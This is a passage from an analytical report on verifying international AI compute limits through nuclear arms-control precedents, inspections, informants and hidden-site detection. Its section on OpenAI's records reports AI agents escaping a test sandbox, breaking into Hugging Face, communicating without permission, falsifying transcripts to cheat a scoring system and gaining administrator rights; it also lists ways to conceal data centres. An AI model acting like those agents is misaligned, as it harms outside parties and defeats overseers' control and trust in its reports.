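The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues that the Carter administration introduced this correction to avoid confronting Moscow, and that Soviet tests soon appeared to exceed the limit again even with it. A correction that turns violations into compliance deserves scrutiny, but the Alaskan test had revealed the problem nine years before the leaders signed the treaty. The yields that Soviet researchers published in 1989 also barely changed the formula for the Kazakh site.

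The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many came out above it. Random error would produce such results even if both countries complied, because about half the measurements of a test at exactly 150 kilotons should come out higher.

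Van der Vink had directed this study, so his later article with Paine does not independently support it. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) also blamed geology for the false accusations. Perhaps more persuasively, the study reports that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit.

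Some officials also misused the uncertainty. The government rated its method as accurate to a factor of two, so 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 might have been 300. That was possible, but a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below. It had the same chance of being measured above 600, so the Soviet Union could not have relied on luck to hide a test that large.

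In 1988 the head of the US arms control agency went further. He testified that the United States could not verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviet Union was complying, and gave this as the reason for calling violations likely. In effect, he moved the burden of proof to the Soviet Union and treated the weakness of the American method as evidence of guilt. The treaty provided for an exchange of data that would have reduced the uncertainty, but only after ratification, and the United States had not ratified it. The exchange took place in June 1988.

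Combining different seismic measurements could also have reduced the random error. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, their combined factor is K^(1/√Z), so three methods with a factor of two each have a combined factor of about 1.5. But the Office of Technology Assessment warns that combining methods does not reduce an error they all share. As with the faulty tap, more readings would have made the wrong answer look more certain. The remedy was to calibrate by measuring explosions of known yield at each site.

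In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured an explosion at the other's test site. The Americans preferred a method called CORRTEX, which tracks the shock wave with a cable in a nearby hole. The US government claimed that it was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. CORRTEX put the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. US officials insisted that the test had complied, and the Soviet news agency reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons. At the claimed accuracy, a reading of 160 fits any yield from about 123 to 208 kilotons, so the officials were probably right, but they were relying on an allowance for error that the United States had refused the Soviet Union.

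The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the experiments led to ratification in December 1990. Van der Vink and Paine, however, think officials promoted CORRTEX partly to delay a complete test ban. They argue that seismic stations inside the Soviet Union would have been about as accurate as CORRTEX after calibration. Also in 1990, the annual US report on Soviet compliance dropped the word "likely" and said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit.

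### A small earthquake in the Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a small event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has a nuclear test site. Russia had signed the comprehensive test ban the year before. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials said the event had "explosive characteristics", and a Russian minister called it an ordinary earthquake.

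The technical system worked quickly even though the nearest station, in northern Norway, was out of service that day. The prototype data centre located the event automatically within about an hour, and its experts reviewed the location a few days later. Richards and Kim describe further evidence that the event was not a nuclear test:

- At a Finnish station outside the treaty's network, the slower seismic waves arrived about eight seconds later, relative to the fast ones, than they had after a Soviet nuclear test. The source therefore could not have been at the test site.
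- At the same station, the balance between the two kinds of wave resembled that of an earthquake.
- An aftershock followed about four hours later, and a small nuclear explosion there would not have produced a detectable one.

Ringdal and colleagues (1997) confirmed that the event took place under the Kara Sea, at least 100 kilometres from the test site, but could not establish the event's depth. The sea there is about 400 metres deep, and Richards and Kim thought a secret nuclear test in such a place was not credible without other evidence, such as a huge drilling operation.

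The US government still took 80 days to reach a verdict. The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) reports the conclusions of a panel convened by the CIA's director. The panel found that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments at Novaya Zemlya in mid-August, but that the seismic event was almost certainly not nuclear and not related to them. It would not say whether the event was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion, though many seismologists were already sure that it was an earthquake.

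The activity at the test site may help explain the suspicion, because it made a nuclear test seem more likely before anyone had examined the seismic waves. But the activity and the tremor coincided by chance. Richards and Kim blame the confusion on the US government's lack of a proper forum for weighing technical evidence. The director of the data centre had permission to present its analysis to researchers that September, but then lost that permission.

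The panel's caution was also useful, because the panel could rule out a violation without identifying the cause. Experts on the 40 logs could do the same if the rest of the record accounts for so much chip time that a banned run would not fit into the gap. They would not need to establish whether a disk or a person caused the gap.

### What outsiders could establish from OpenAI's records

A more recent example comes from AI, although it involved a company rather than a state. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The agents escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)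 shows how much outsiders can learn from the records of the party under investigation if that party cooperates.

Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They analysed over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. They could also reconstruct the order of events and how the agents divided the work. The reasoning in the transcripts suggested that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

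METR's first set of transcripts was far less complete. OpenAI had selected these 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR tried to trace a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them, most of those agents were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the analysis and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler and more transparent search. In the combined set, METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and linked six more to a likely author. It estimated that the combined set covered a bit over 90% of the activity.

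B could use the same method on A. It would draw random entries from one record, such as the traffic hashes, and look for the matching work in another, such as the job logs. This is a practical way to test whether a declared data centre's records are complete without relying on A's assurance that it has handed over everything. The test would not reveal activity missing from both records.

METR was less sure that the records were genuine. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had falsified while experimenting with ways to deceive the scoring system. The falsifications METR found were all small and obvious, but it could not exclude more convincing ones. METR also thought it unlikely that agents had deleted messages in ways that affected its conclusions, but could not rule this out. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the messages,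 and METR later analysed a copy made the next day. Independent hashes of each message, stored outside OpenAI's systems from the start, would have revealed later changes, but not falsehoods in the original entries.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyze them. About 5% of the agents in the incident were instances of the same model. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled its researchers. A would have similar grounds to reject an analysis by B's AI model.

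OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates, could remove confidential details from the report, and excluded its own security measures and internal inquiry from the questions. METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. It stands by its findings, but says some of its editing decisions were influenced by concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Inspectors who depend on a state's permission to return would feel similar pressure.

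METR could not run the main model involved in the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough inquiry needs access to every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. State A would probably resist most of these requests.

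OpenAI had good reason to admit that the attack took place, since Hugging Face had already disclosed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that its models compromised Hugging Face's systems. The investigators therefore had to explain a known event, while B has to find out whether one occurred, with a much less cooperative partner.

### An allowance for honest faults

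The 150-kiloton treaty included an understanding, nicknamed the "whoops" clause, that allowed one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Weapon designers could not predict the exact yield of a test, so without the clause a small miscalculation could have caused a treaty crisis.

An AI agreement needs something similar for failed checks. In the earlier example, an honest A produced an average of 2.3 false alarms a quarter, and a cheating A produced about five alarms. If six alarms in a quarter triggered an investigation, an honest A would be investigated in about 3% of quarters, but a cheating A would escape investigation in more than half. A higher threshold would protect honest states better but make cheating easier.

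Counting alarms is therefore not enough, and the agreement should also limit the chip time that A may leave unexplained. Suppose the limit is 0.5% of each quarter's chip time, equal to 50 of A's 10,000 chips running continuously. A banned run would not fit into one quarter's allowance, but at the faster, 8-bit speed, A could complete it in about eight months by using the full allowance every quarter. The states would have to track the total over a year or more and investigate if A always came close to the limit.

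Cankaya's draft explains why such an allowance must not become a standing excuse. In a model it borrows from cryptography, a state that wants to cheat unnoticed will hold back if the chance of detection times the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. The need to attribute an anomaly to cheating lowers the chance that a penalty follows. If B has a 95% chance of spotting an anomaly but A can pass off four out of five as malfunctions, A faces only a 19% chance of being penalized.

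### What an investigation would have to include

Cankaya's draft says that some failed checks should lead to an investigation, but it leaves the details for later because they are partly a political question. Its only requirement is that agreed stages of increasing disclosure reliably attribute the failure to either technical error or malice. That seems too strict, because the Kara Sea panel never settled the cause, and some disk failures will leave no trace of theirs. The procedure needs a third outcome, "cause not established", with consequences both states have accepted in advance. For example, State A could lose part of its allowance and have to keep extra copies of its data.

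The two states would also have to agree on the following:

1. **Measured fault rates.** Before the limits take effect, both states would run known work in each other's monitored data centres, break some disks on purpose and stage hidden training runs. This would replace the invented 5% and 90% with real figures, much as calibration did for nuclear tests.
2. **A definition of an anomaly.** A failed check would count only if it failed again on different equipment. Both sides would then have to keep the disks, taps and software involved.
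3. **Stages of disclosure.** A might first supply repair records, then access logs and the failed disks, and finally make its engineers available for interviews. The investigators would have to say in writing which question remained open before they could demand the next stage.
4. **Control over the selection of evidence.** The investigators would choose the search terms and test the results for completeness. If A chose the records, it could leave out the important ones, even by accident.
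5. **Authorship.** The experts would state how much more likely the evidence is under a violation than under an honest fault, and those who disagreed could attach their reasons. Governments would make the determination separately.
6. **Faults on B's side.** The investigation must be able to conclude that B's tap or software caused the anomaly, or that B triggered it deliberately to extract information.
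7. **Deadlines and revisions.** Governments may need an answer within days, while the best evidence can take weeks to arrive, as Richards and Kim observe. METR expanded and revised its report after both of its return visits to OpenAI. The experts should therefore label an early finding as provisional and set a date for reviewing it, and neither government should base a determination on it before then.

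## When an in-person inspection is needed

State B can ask to visit State A's data centre before experts have explained the 40 failed logs. A visit may be the quickest way to explain them, and it is the only way to answer some questions.

### What only people on site can check

A's register cannot show that all 10,000 declared chips are still in the building. At eight chips to a server, the data centre should hold 1,250 servers. If A had moved 320 chips elsewhere, 40 servers would be missing or empty. Inspectors who chose about 90 of the 1,250 servers at random and checked inside each would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was missing or empty.

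Inspectors also have to look for cables without taps by following the fibres from the racks to the outside wall and comparing them with the plans that both states approved. Cameras and seals can help detect tampering, and the IAEA uses over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. A camera may show a technician opening a cabinet, but an inspector has to look inside to learn what the technician changed.

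If B suspects an undeclared building, it will want to know what is inside. Heavy, steady electricity use could come from AI chips, but also from cryptocurrency mining, a cold store or a telephone exchange.

Inspectors who arrive after a training run has ended may find the chips but not learn what they computed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that data centre inspections would probably catch unauthorised training only if the chips kept some form of activity log. Without logs, inspectors would depend on whatever the inspected party had left on its disks.

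### Looking for an undeclared site

A state can't inspect a hidden data centre until it knows where it is. In 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* listed five ways to look for hidden data centres without the host state's consent: satellites and aircraft, electricity data, customs records, bank transactions and informants. It also described ways to evade each method, such as building underground and pumping the heat into a lake, putting the data centre inside a power plant, buying through shell companies, or using older or domestically made chips. The paper did not work out how small a site would have to be to escape these methods.

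In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory conclude that sites with AI chips equivalent to 10,000 H100s or more are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. Detection becomes much harder below that size, they find.

Cooling equipment is the main giveaway. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs an array of cooling towers, yet the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Among American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres, only 3% have a cooling tower. Smaller data centres use ordinary equipment. The table combines these descriptions with the training times for State A's chips:

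| H100-equivalents at the site | Time to reach the ban's threshold | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 290 days | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A hidden cluster of 320 chips could complete a banned run in 90 days, and it would be much smaller than satellites can reliably find. It would draw about a third of a megawatt, and electricity companies have millions of customers of roughly that size.

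The 10,000 figure is only a rough guide. It rests on one researcher's test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed the four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody had deliberately hidden these sites, and the pair think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if it were actively concealed.

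B could look for missing chips instead of buildings. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, but that would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for about 3,000 clusters of 320 chips. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is, and Epoch's survey of large data centres located only 15% of the chips.

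This gap should narrow once the states track new chips from the factory, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the older chips will last only a few years. But better algorithms may let a state do more with them in the meantime.

### People who might talk

An engineer who has worked at a secret site can give B its address, which makes informants especially valuable for finding small clusters. But small sites employ fewer people, so they have fewer potential informants.

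Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report a hidden cluster or a false declaration in good faith. They could report anonymously to the agreement's technical body or another state. Confidentiality contracts could not bind them. Other parties would have to offer them and their families asylum and safe passage, and retaliation against an informant would break the agreement. Nuclear safeguards contain no comparable protection.

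The draft does not offer informants payment, which some governments might regard as bribing citizens to betray their country. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In a case against Merrill Lynch, three people received $83 million after a $415 million settlement. Rewards might work for AI too. At 2025 prices, 320 H100s cost about $10 million, and B could offer an informant that much and still consider it cheap. A large reward would also attract invented stories, so B should treat a tip as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

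A could prevent its engineers from contacting anyone. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* therefore suggests regular in-person interviews. The MIRI draft includes interviews with researchers, but it lets their home state oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. Few engineers would report their government with one of its officials in the room. Private interviews with everyone in a certain job would be safer, because an informant would not stand out by attending.

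### How much suspicion justifies a visit

A visit is worth ordering if its cost is lower than the loss it can be expected to prevent. Suppose that it costs 1 unit, including the disruption and the risk to A's secrets, and prevents a loss of 20 units if A has broken the agreement. It is then worthwhile if:

chance of a violation × 20 > 1

That means any chance above 5%. In the earlier example, one repeated anomaly raised the chance to about 15%, so B should ask for a visit. A determination, however, would need two or three anomalies.

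The 5% threshold applies only if the visit would uncover any violation in time to prevent the loss. If inspectors would do so in only half of cases, the threshold rises to 10%. If they would do so in only a quarter, it rises to 20%, and one anomaly is no longer enough to justify a visit.

B should still carry out any quick remote check first. If a second, independent check finds nothing wrong, the chance of a violation drops from 15% to about 2%, and the visit is no longer justified. If the second check would take weeks, waiting for it could be worse than making the visit.

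Governments that agree on this rule may still disagree about a particular visit. A third country that trusted A and put the chance of cheating at 0.1% before the anomaly would put it at only 1.8% afterwards. It could vote in good faith against a visit that B had good reason to want. Whether the visit happens therefore depends heavily on who votes and on what happens if they do not reach a decision.

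### Who can order a visit

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* favours the state requesting an inspection. Preparations begin as soon as the request meets the formal requirements. The council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. If the council later finds that the state abused its right to request an inspection, it considers whether that state should pay some of the costs.

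Negotiators of the nuclear test-ban treaty argued at length over the same issue. Some governments wanted a "red light" system, in which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Others wanted a "green light" system, in which an inspection needs the council's approval, in some versions by a two-thirds majority. According to the commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, the compromise requires 30 votes in favour from the 51-member council. Once on site, inspectors report within 25 days and may then continue unless a majority votes to stop them. Drilling for radioactive samples needs a separate majority vote.

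The difference matters most when governments would prefer not to take sides, because an abstention helps the requesting state under the chemical weapons rule and the suspected state under the test-ban rule.

| Agreement | What it takes to start a visit | What can stop it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A request from one state | Three quarters of the council, without the two states concerned | At least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country |
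| Test-ban treaty | A request and 30 council votes | Fewer than 30 votes in favour | Arrival in the country within six days of the request |
| IAEA special inspection | A request from the agency | In practice, the state's refusal, which can lead to a finding of non-compliance | North Korea never let the inspectors in |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Consensus of the Executive Council | One council member | Access within 24 hours of the council's call |

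### North Korea's refusal

The IAEA can ask for a special inspection, which goes beyond its routine visits, even if no rival government has made an accusation. The best-known case began with a mismatch in the records, much like the dispute between A and B.

In May 1992 North Korea gave the agency its first declaration of nuclear material. According to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, the agency's analysis of plutonium and waste did not match the declaration and suggested there was more plutonium somewhere. The agency asked to see two sites that appeared to store nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the Director General formally invoked the special inspection procedure. North Korea refused again, and on 12 March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

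On 1 April the IAEA Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to comply. According to the Nautilus Institute, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June but allowed only limited inspections during 1993 and 1994. It tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009.

The agency's Board could act without proof that hidden plutonium existed. But its finding did not get inspectors into the two buildings, and the delay gave North Korea time to move or disguise whatever was there. An AI agreement would have to work faster, since A could complete a banned run in days or weeks.

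B should be careful about treating a refusal as evidence of guilt. Suppose a guilty A would refuse a visit 95% of the time, and an honest A would refuse 50% of the time because the building also holds military secrets. A refusal would then raise the chance of a violation only from 15% to 26%. If an honest A would refuse just 10% of the time, a refusal would raise the chance to 63%. These rates are invented, but they show that a refusal is stronger evidence of a violation when limits on what inspectors may see leave honest states with fewer good reasons to refuse.

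The Washington Institute, an American think tank, rejects the view that special inspections will never be needed. It reports that the Board had decided to use them "in rare occasions only", and that some people came to hold this view. If special inspections are rare, asking for one looks like an accusation, which makes the next request harder.

Inspections need not be hostile. In April 1992 Romania asked the IAEA for a special inspection after discovering that laboratories had carried out undeclared research on nuclear fuel under its former regime. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992) contains the agency's letter about the request. Romania's new government had little reason to protect the old one, so the example may not apply to A. Still, if a disk fault really had damaged the 40 logs, inviting inspectors would be A's best way to prove it.

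### A council with only two members

The consensus rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues also covers challenge inspections. The United States and China would be the Council's first two members, and either could block a visit to its own territory with a single vote. Even after agreeing to a visit, it could reject the proposed inspectors.

A would also face milder consequences for blocking a visit than North Korea did for refusing one. North Korea's refusal broke its safeguards agreement. The MIRI draft requires a state to open the site within 24 hours once the Council calls for an inspection, but A can prevent that call by voting no, which the agreement allows.

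The draft partly makes up for this by having the United States and China each run an independent verification effort. Each country uses its own intelligence agencies and receives everything the technical body collects. B could therefore form an opinion without A's consent and keep watching a suspected building from outside, although its satellites could not count the chips inside.

The veto matters less at declared data centres, where the draft provides for continuous monitoring that may include resident inspectors. These inspectors could check the servers and cables associated with the 40 failed logs without waiting for the Council to call a challenge inspection. The veto is most harmful at undeclared sites, where there are no inspectors and satellites are least useful.

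As a last resort, and on credible evidence, the draft lets a state sabotage or even bomb a site without the Council's approval, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Oddly, this means B would need A's vote to visit a building but not to attack it.

It would be better to entitle each side to a small number of visits without a Council vote. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year on any party's territory, but the Council must approve each one. If B could use, say, five of the 20 without asking the Council, refusing one would break the agreement, and B would have an option short of force.

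The draft's rules for the 24 hours before access also have a gap. They allow searches of vehicles leaving the site, which would make it harder for A to remove an illegal cluster, but they don't mention searches of arriving vehicles. If A had moved 320 declared chips to another site, it would want to bring them back before the count, and the 40 servers holding them would fit into a few lorries.

### Why governments have not asked

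No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997, even though the voting rule makes one hard to stop. In April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. The Pentagon acknowledged afterwards that Syria probably still had some ability to carry out chemical attacks. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses a question raised by Paul Walker of the environmental organisation Green Cross International, who asked why the United States had not requested an inspection of the sites if it knew enough about them to bomb them.

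Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that a great power can protect a violator. Russia supported Syria, but it could not have stopped an inspection unless three quarters of the council agreed, so the obstacle must have been political or practical.

The text of the convention suggests other deterrents. The requesting state must supply the information behind its suspicion, which could expose a spy or show what its satellites can see. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the suspect has moved the evidence, the result embarrasses the requesting state and makes the suspect look innocent. In Syria's case, other international missions were also investigating, so a government could pursue the matter without making its own formal request.

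B would face all of these problems with a hidden AI site. If an informant gave B the address, A might identify the informant from B's inspection request. An AI agreement could let B show its evidence only to the head of the technical body, who would confirm that the request was serious. A would then learn where the inspectors were going but not how B had found the site.

### Letting the data order the visit

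Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose triggering inspections automatically, which would make a visit less of an insult. They also envisage a monitoring network that would use data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use.

To avoid constant false alarms, a failed check must not trigger an inspection if the failure disappears when someone repeats the check. Even then, most visits would find nothing if one repeated anomaly were enough to send inspectors. With the error rates used earlier and 100 violations in 10,000 quarters, that rule would lead to 585 visits and uncover 90 violations. Requiring two independent anomalies would lead to about 106 visits and uncover 81 violations.

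With the losses assumed above, the stricter rule is better. It misses nine more violations, which adds 180 units of loss, but it avoids almost 480 visits at 1 unit each. This result depends on the second check being quick and independent of the first. If a faulty tap can set off both alarms, requiring both does little to protect an honest A.

Both sides could also exploit an automatic rule. A could learn exactly how much unexplained activity it can carry out without triggering an inspection, and B could try to produce anomalies with its own equipment to gain access to A's sites. It seems sensible to count an anomaly only if A's equipment or a third party's shows it too, and to have the technical body visit a few sites at random.

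Automatic triggers for inspection are least useful for undeclared sites, which send no computing data to anyone. Governments are also most reluctant to make accusations about these sites. Electricity records might trigger an inspection of a large undeclared site, but someone will probably still have to request an inspection if the site is 320 chips in an ordinary building.

### Three visits a year or seven

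If an agreement limits visits, its parties must decide how many are enough. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to agreeing on a number in early 1963, during talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. According to War on the Rocks, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while Washington asked for seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

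Neither number came from a technical calculation, as War on the Rocks points out. Each reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate and how much spying it feared. Some arithmetic suggests why science could not settle the number of inspections. If there had been 50 ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors had chosen among them at random, three visits would have covered 6% of them and seven would have covered 14%. But inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious places first, so the value of each visit depended heavily on how well seismologists could rank the tremors.

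The same applies to the 20 visits in the MIRI draft. Suppose A had 100 monitored data centres and honest faults at each produced a repeated anomaly in 5% of quarters. That would make 20 anomalies a year. If each led to a visit, B would have none left for an undeclared site. Visits to declared data centres should therefore not count towards the limit. The limit should apply to surprise visits elsewhere, since A has more reason to fear that B will use those for spying.

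### Inspectors who stay

Resident inspectors avoid many of these difficulties because they can inspect without anyone first making an accusation. American inspectors stayed outside the missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years. According to Scher and colleagues, they could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and x-ray some of them, but they could not enter the factory.

Resident inspectors at the gates of A's data centre would notice 40 servers leaving between two updates of the register, and they would see the servers come back. But A can train a model without moving anything through the gate, whereas a missile has to leave the factory before anyone can use it. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors, cameras and monitoring equipment inside. They cite American nuclear power plants, each of which has two resident government inspectors.

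AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with physical access and permission to read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs. The companies already collect most of this information, so the states would not have to wait for secure taps or new chips. Inspectors could question staff and use AI systems to search the records. They could also check compliance with rules that can't be checked by counting computing operations, such as a ban on letting AI systems carry out AI research by themselves.

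One objection to inspections is that each side would see the other's most valuable technology. The article replies that AI companies protect their secrets so poorly that a determined state can steal them anyway. That may be true of some research ideas, but the article doesn't show how much inspectors would learn beyond what a state could already steal. War on the Rocks also raises concerns about national secrets, including how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and which data centres support its military. A government might accept the loss of a company's secrets but still refuse to reveal national ones.

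Resident inspectors also cannot watch a site they do not know about. To find hidden projects, AI Frontiers relies on chip makers' production and sales records, satellite images and electricity data. It expects these to make large projects hard to hide, which is probably right. Smaller clusters are probably easier to hide, given the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot account for. Resident inspectors would suit A's declared data centre, but B would need a tip and the right to make a surprise visit to inspect a 320-chip cluster in an ordinary building.

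## How to inspect a data centre without exposing its secrets

Suppose State B's request succeeds and inspectors go to State A's data centre. They need to find out whether all 10,000 chips are there, whether every cable out of the building passes through a tap, and why 40 logs do not match their hashes. To do this, they must walk past machines that serve A's companies and perhaps its army. If A has complied with the agreement, it wants the inspectors to see enough to confirm that and very little else.

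### Why more access can prevent an agreement

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states often fail to find this balance. Their argument has six steps:

1. Arming is expensive, so two rivals could usually both gain from an agreement to limit it.
2. A state will cheat if it expects to get away with it. The chance of detection therefore has to reach some minimum.
3. If satellites and spies already provide that chance, the states can do without inspections. If not, the state that might cheat has to let inspectors in.
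4. Inspectors learn about more than compliance. They may see how to attack a base or how strong other forces are, and they may recruit spies.
5. Beyond some level of access, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping to the agreement. The other state will not open up that far.
6. If detecting cheating takes more access than the inspected state can safely give, no agreement is possible.

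A simplified version of their formula shows where the minimum comes from. Let s be the chance that a secret breach succeeds in a given period, G the gain from success compared with being caught, c the cost of trying, and R the benefit that a state loses when the agreement collapses. Let d be the chance that the other side detects a breach that has not yet succeeded. The state will comply if:

[s + d × (1 − s)] × R ≥ s × G − c

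The model assumes that a successful breach becomes obvious, so the cheat loses R in that case too. With the invented values s = 0.2, G = 20, c = 1 and R = 5, the right side is 3, and the chance of detection, d, must be at least 50%. If A can safely give only enough access for a 40% chance, A and B cannot reach a deal. A method that hid A's secrets without hiding a breach might raise that chance to 60%, which would make a deal possible.

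Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, but the great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count.

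These cases fit the theory well, but other researchers have put more weight on domestic politics. In a later book, Vaynman also gives domestic politics a large role, arguing that uncertainty after a change of leader can lead adversaries to risk intensive verification.

The severity of the trade-off between inspection and secrecy depends on what else is in the building. *Verification for International AI Governance* calls this trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements, and advises states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. State A could move its military computing out of the declared data centre before any visit, but that would not help if the agreement also covered the military site.

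### Separating the evidence from the secrets

The 2026 article in War on the Rocks proposes a design rule called "filterability", which gives the inspected state a right to check what the inspectors collected. The rule also requires the evidence of compliance to be separable from everything else, both technically and in the way the institutions work. A promise to ignore the rest would not be enough.

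To check a chip count, B needs to know only whether the chips in A's register are present. The inspectors could compare serial numbers inside the building and take away a list of any missing chips, while A kept an identical copy. In an undeclared building, they might need even less information. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues counts three servers with eight H100s each in one building as a cluster that requires monitoring. Inspectors could therefore stop counting at the third server and leave without learning how many more chips the building held. That would be enough to show a breach, although B would want the full number later.

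However, data that looks harmless can reveal more when analysed later. A single report that all chips are working reveals little, but a year of such reports could show how reliable A's computing is and how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications, they might reveal when A's next model is due. The article points out that better AI helps monitors both to detect violations and to infer secrets from the same records.

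Deleting the data after each check would protect A but destroy evidence that might be needed in a later dispute. The states could instead leave the raw data in a sealed store in A's building, while B takes away a hash of it. B could demand a second look but could not search the data at home. The sealed store would not protect A from what inspectors remember, or from what B already knows from other sources.

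### A green light for a bomb

The closest thing to a trial of such a filter is a nuclear disarmament exercise from June 2009, which Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe. Norway played a nuclear power dismantling a bomb, and British inspectors played visitors from a country without nuclear weapons. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt, so nobody could learn anything about a real one.

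The inspectors had to confirm that a closed container held the declared material without seeing the measurements. The two countries had jointly built an information barrier that, like the CIVET system described earlier, gives only a yes-or-no result. A detector recorded the radiation from the container, and a small computer compared it with the declared type of material. The device showed a green or red light and deleted the data. The inspectors used it four times, and it confirmed the material each time.

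The rest of the exercise went less smoothly. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal. Covered tools could have hidden stolen material. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. Both teams still reported high confidence that they had met their obligations, so participants' confidence is a poor test of whether a procedure works.

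The barrier also could not show that the object was a bomb. It confirmed only that the declared kind of material was inside. Norway and the United Kingdom called this the "initialisation problem" and had not solved it. No state would lend inspectors a spare warhead for comparison. Chips are easier to identify, because an inspector can have a chip perform an agreed calculation and can buy an identical one to check it against.

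*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a second exercise, in December 2010, when the two countries swapped roles and used a building at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The organisers told the host to put security first and to wait for requests instead of offering help. The inspectors received no building plans, and the host's vague terms led them to misunderstand what the building was for. They could not work out how someone might smuggle material out, and they left without a suitable plan for future inspections. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that improvised visits are unlikely to be very useful, because a cautious host will restrict them too heavily.

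They continued to develop the barrier. In 2012 they tried it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, then improved its analysis and tested it again in 2014. By 2015 it could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but they still called it a research tool. That took eight years for a device that answers one yes-or-no question, so the sealed room in A's data centre could easily take longer.

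### Lessons from nuclear inspections for chips

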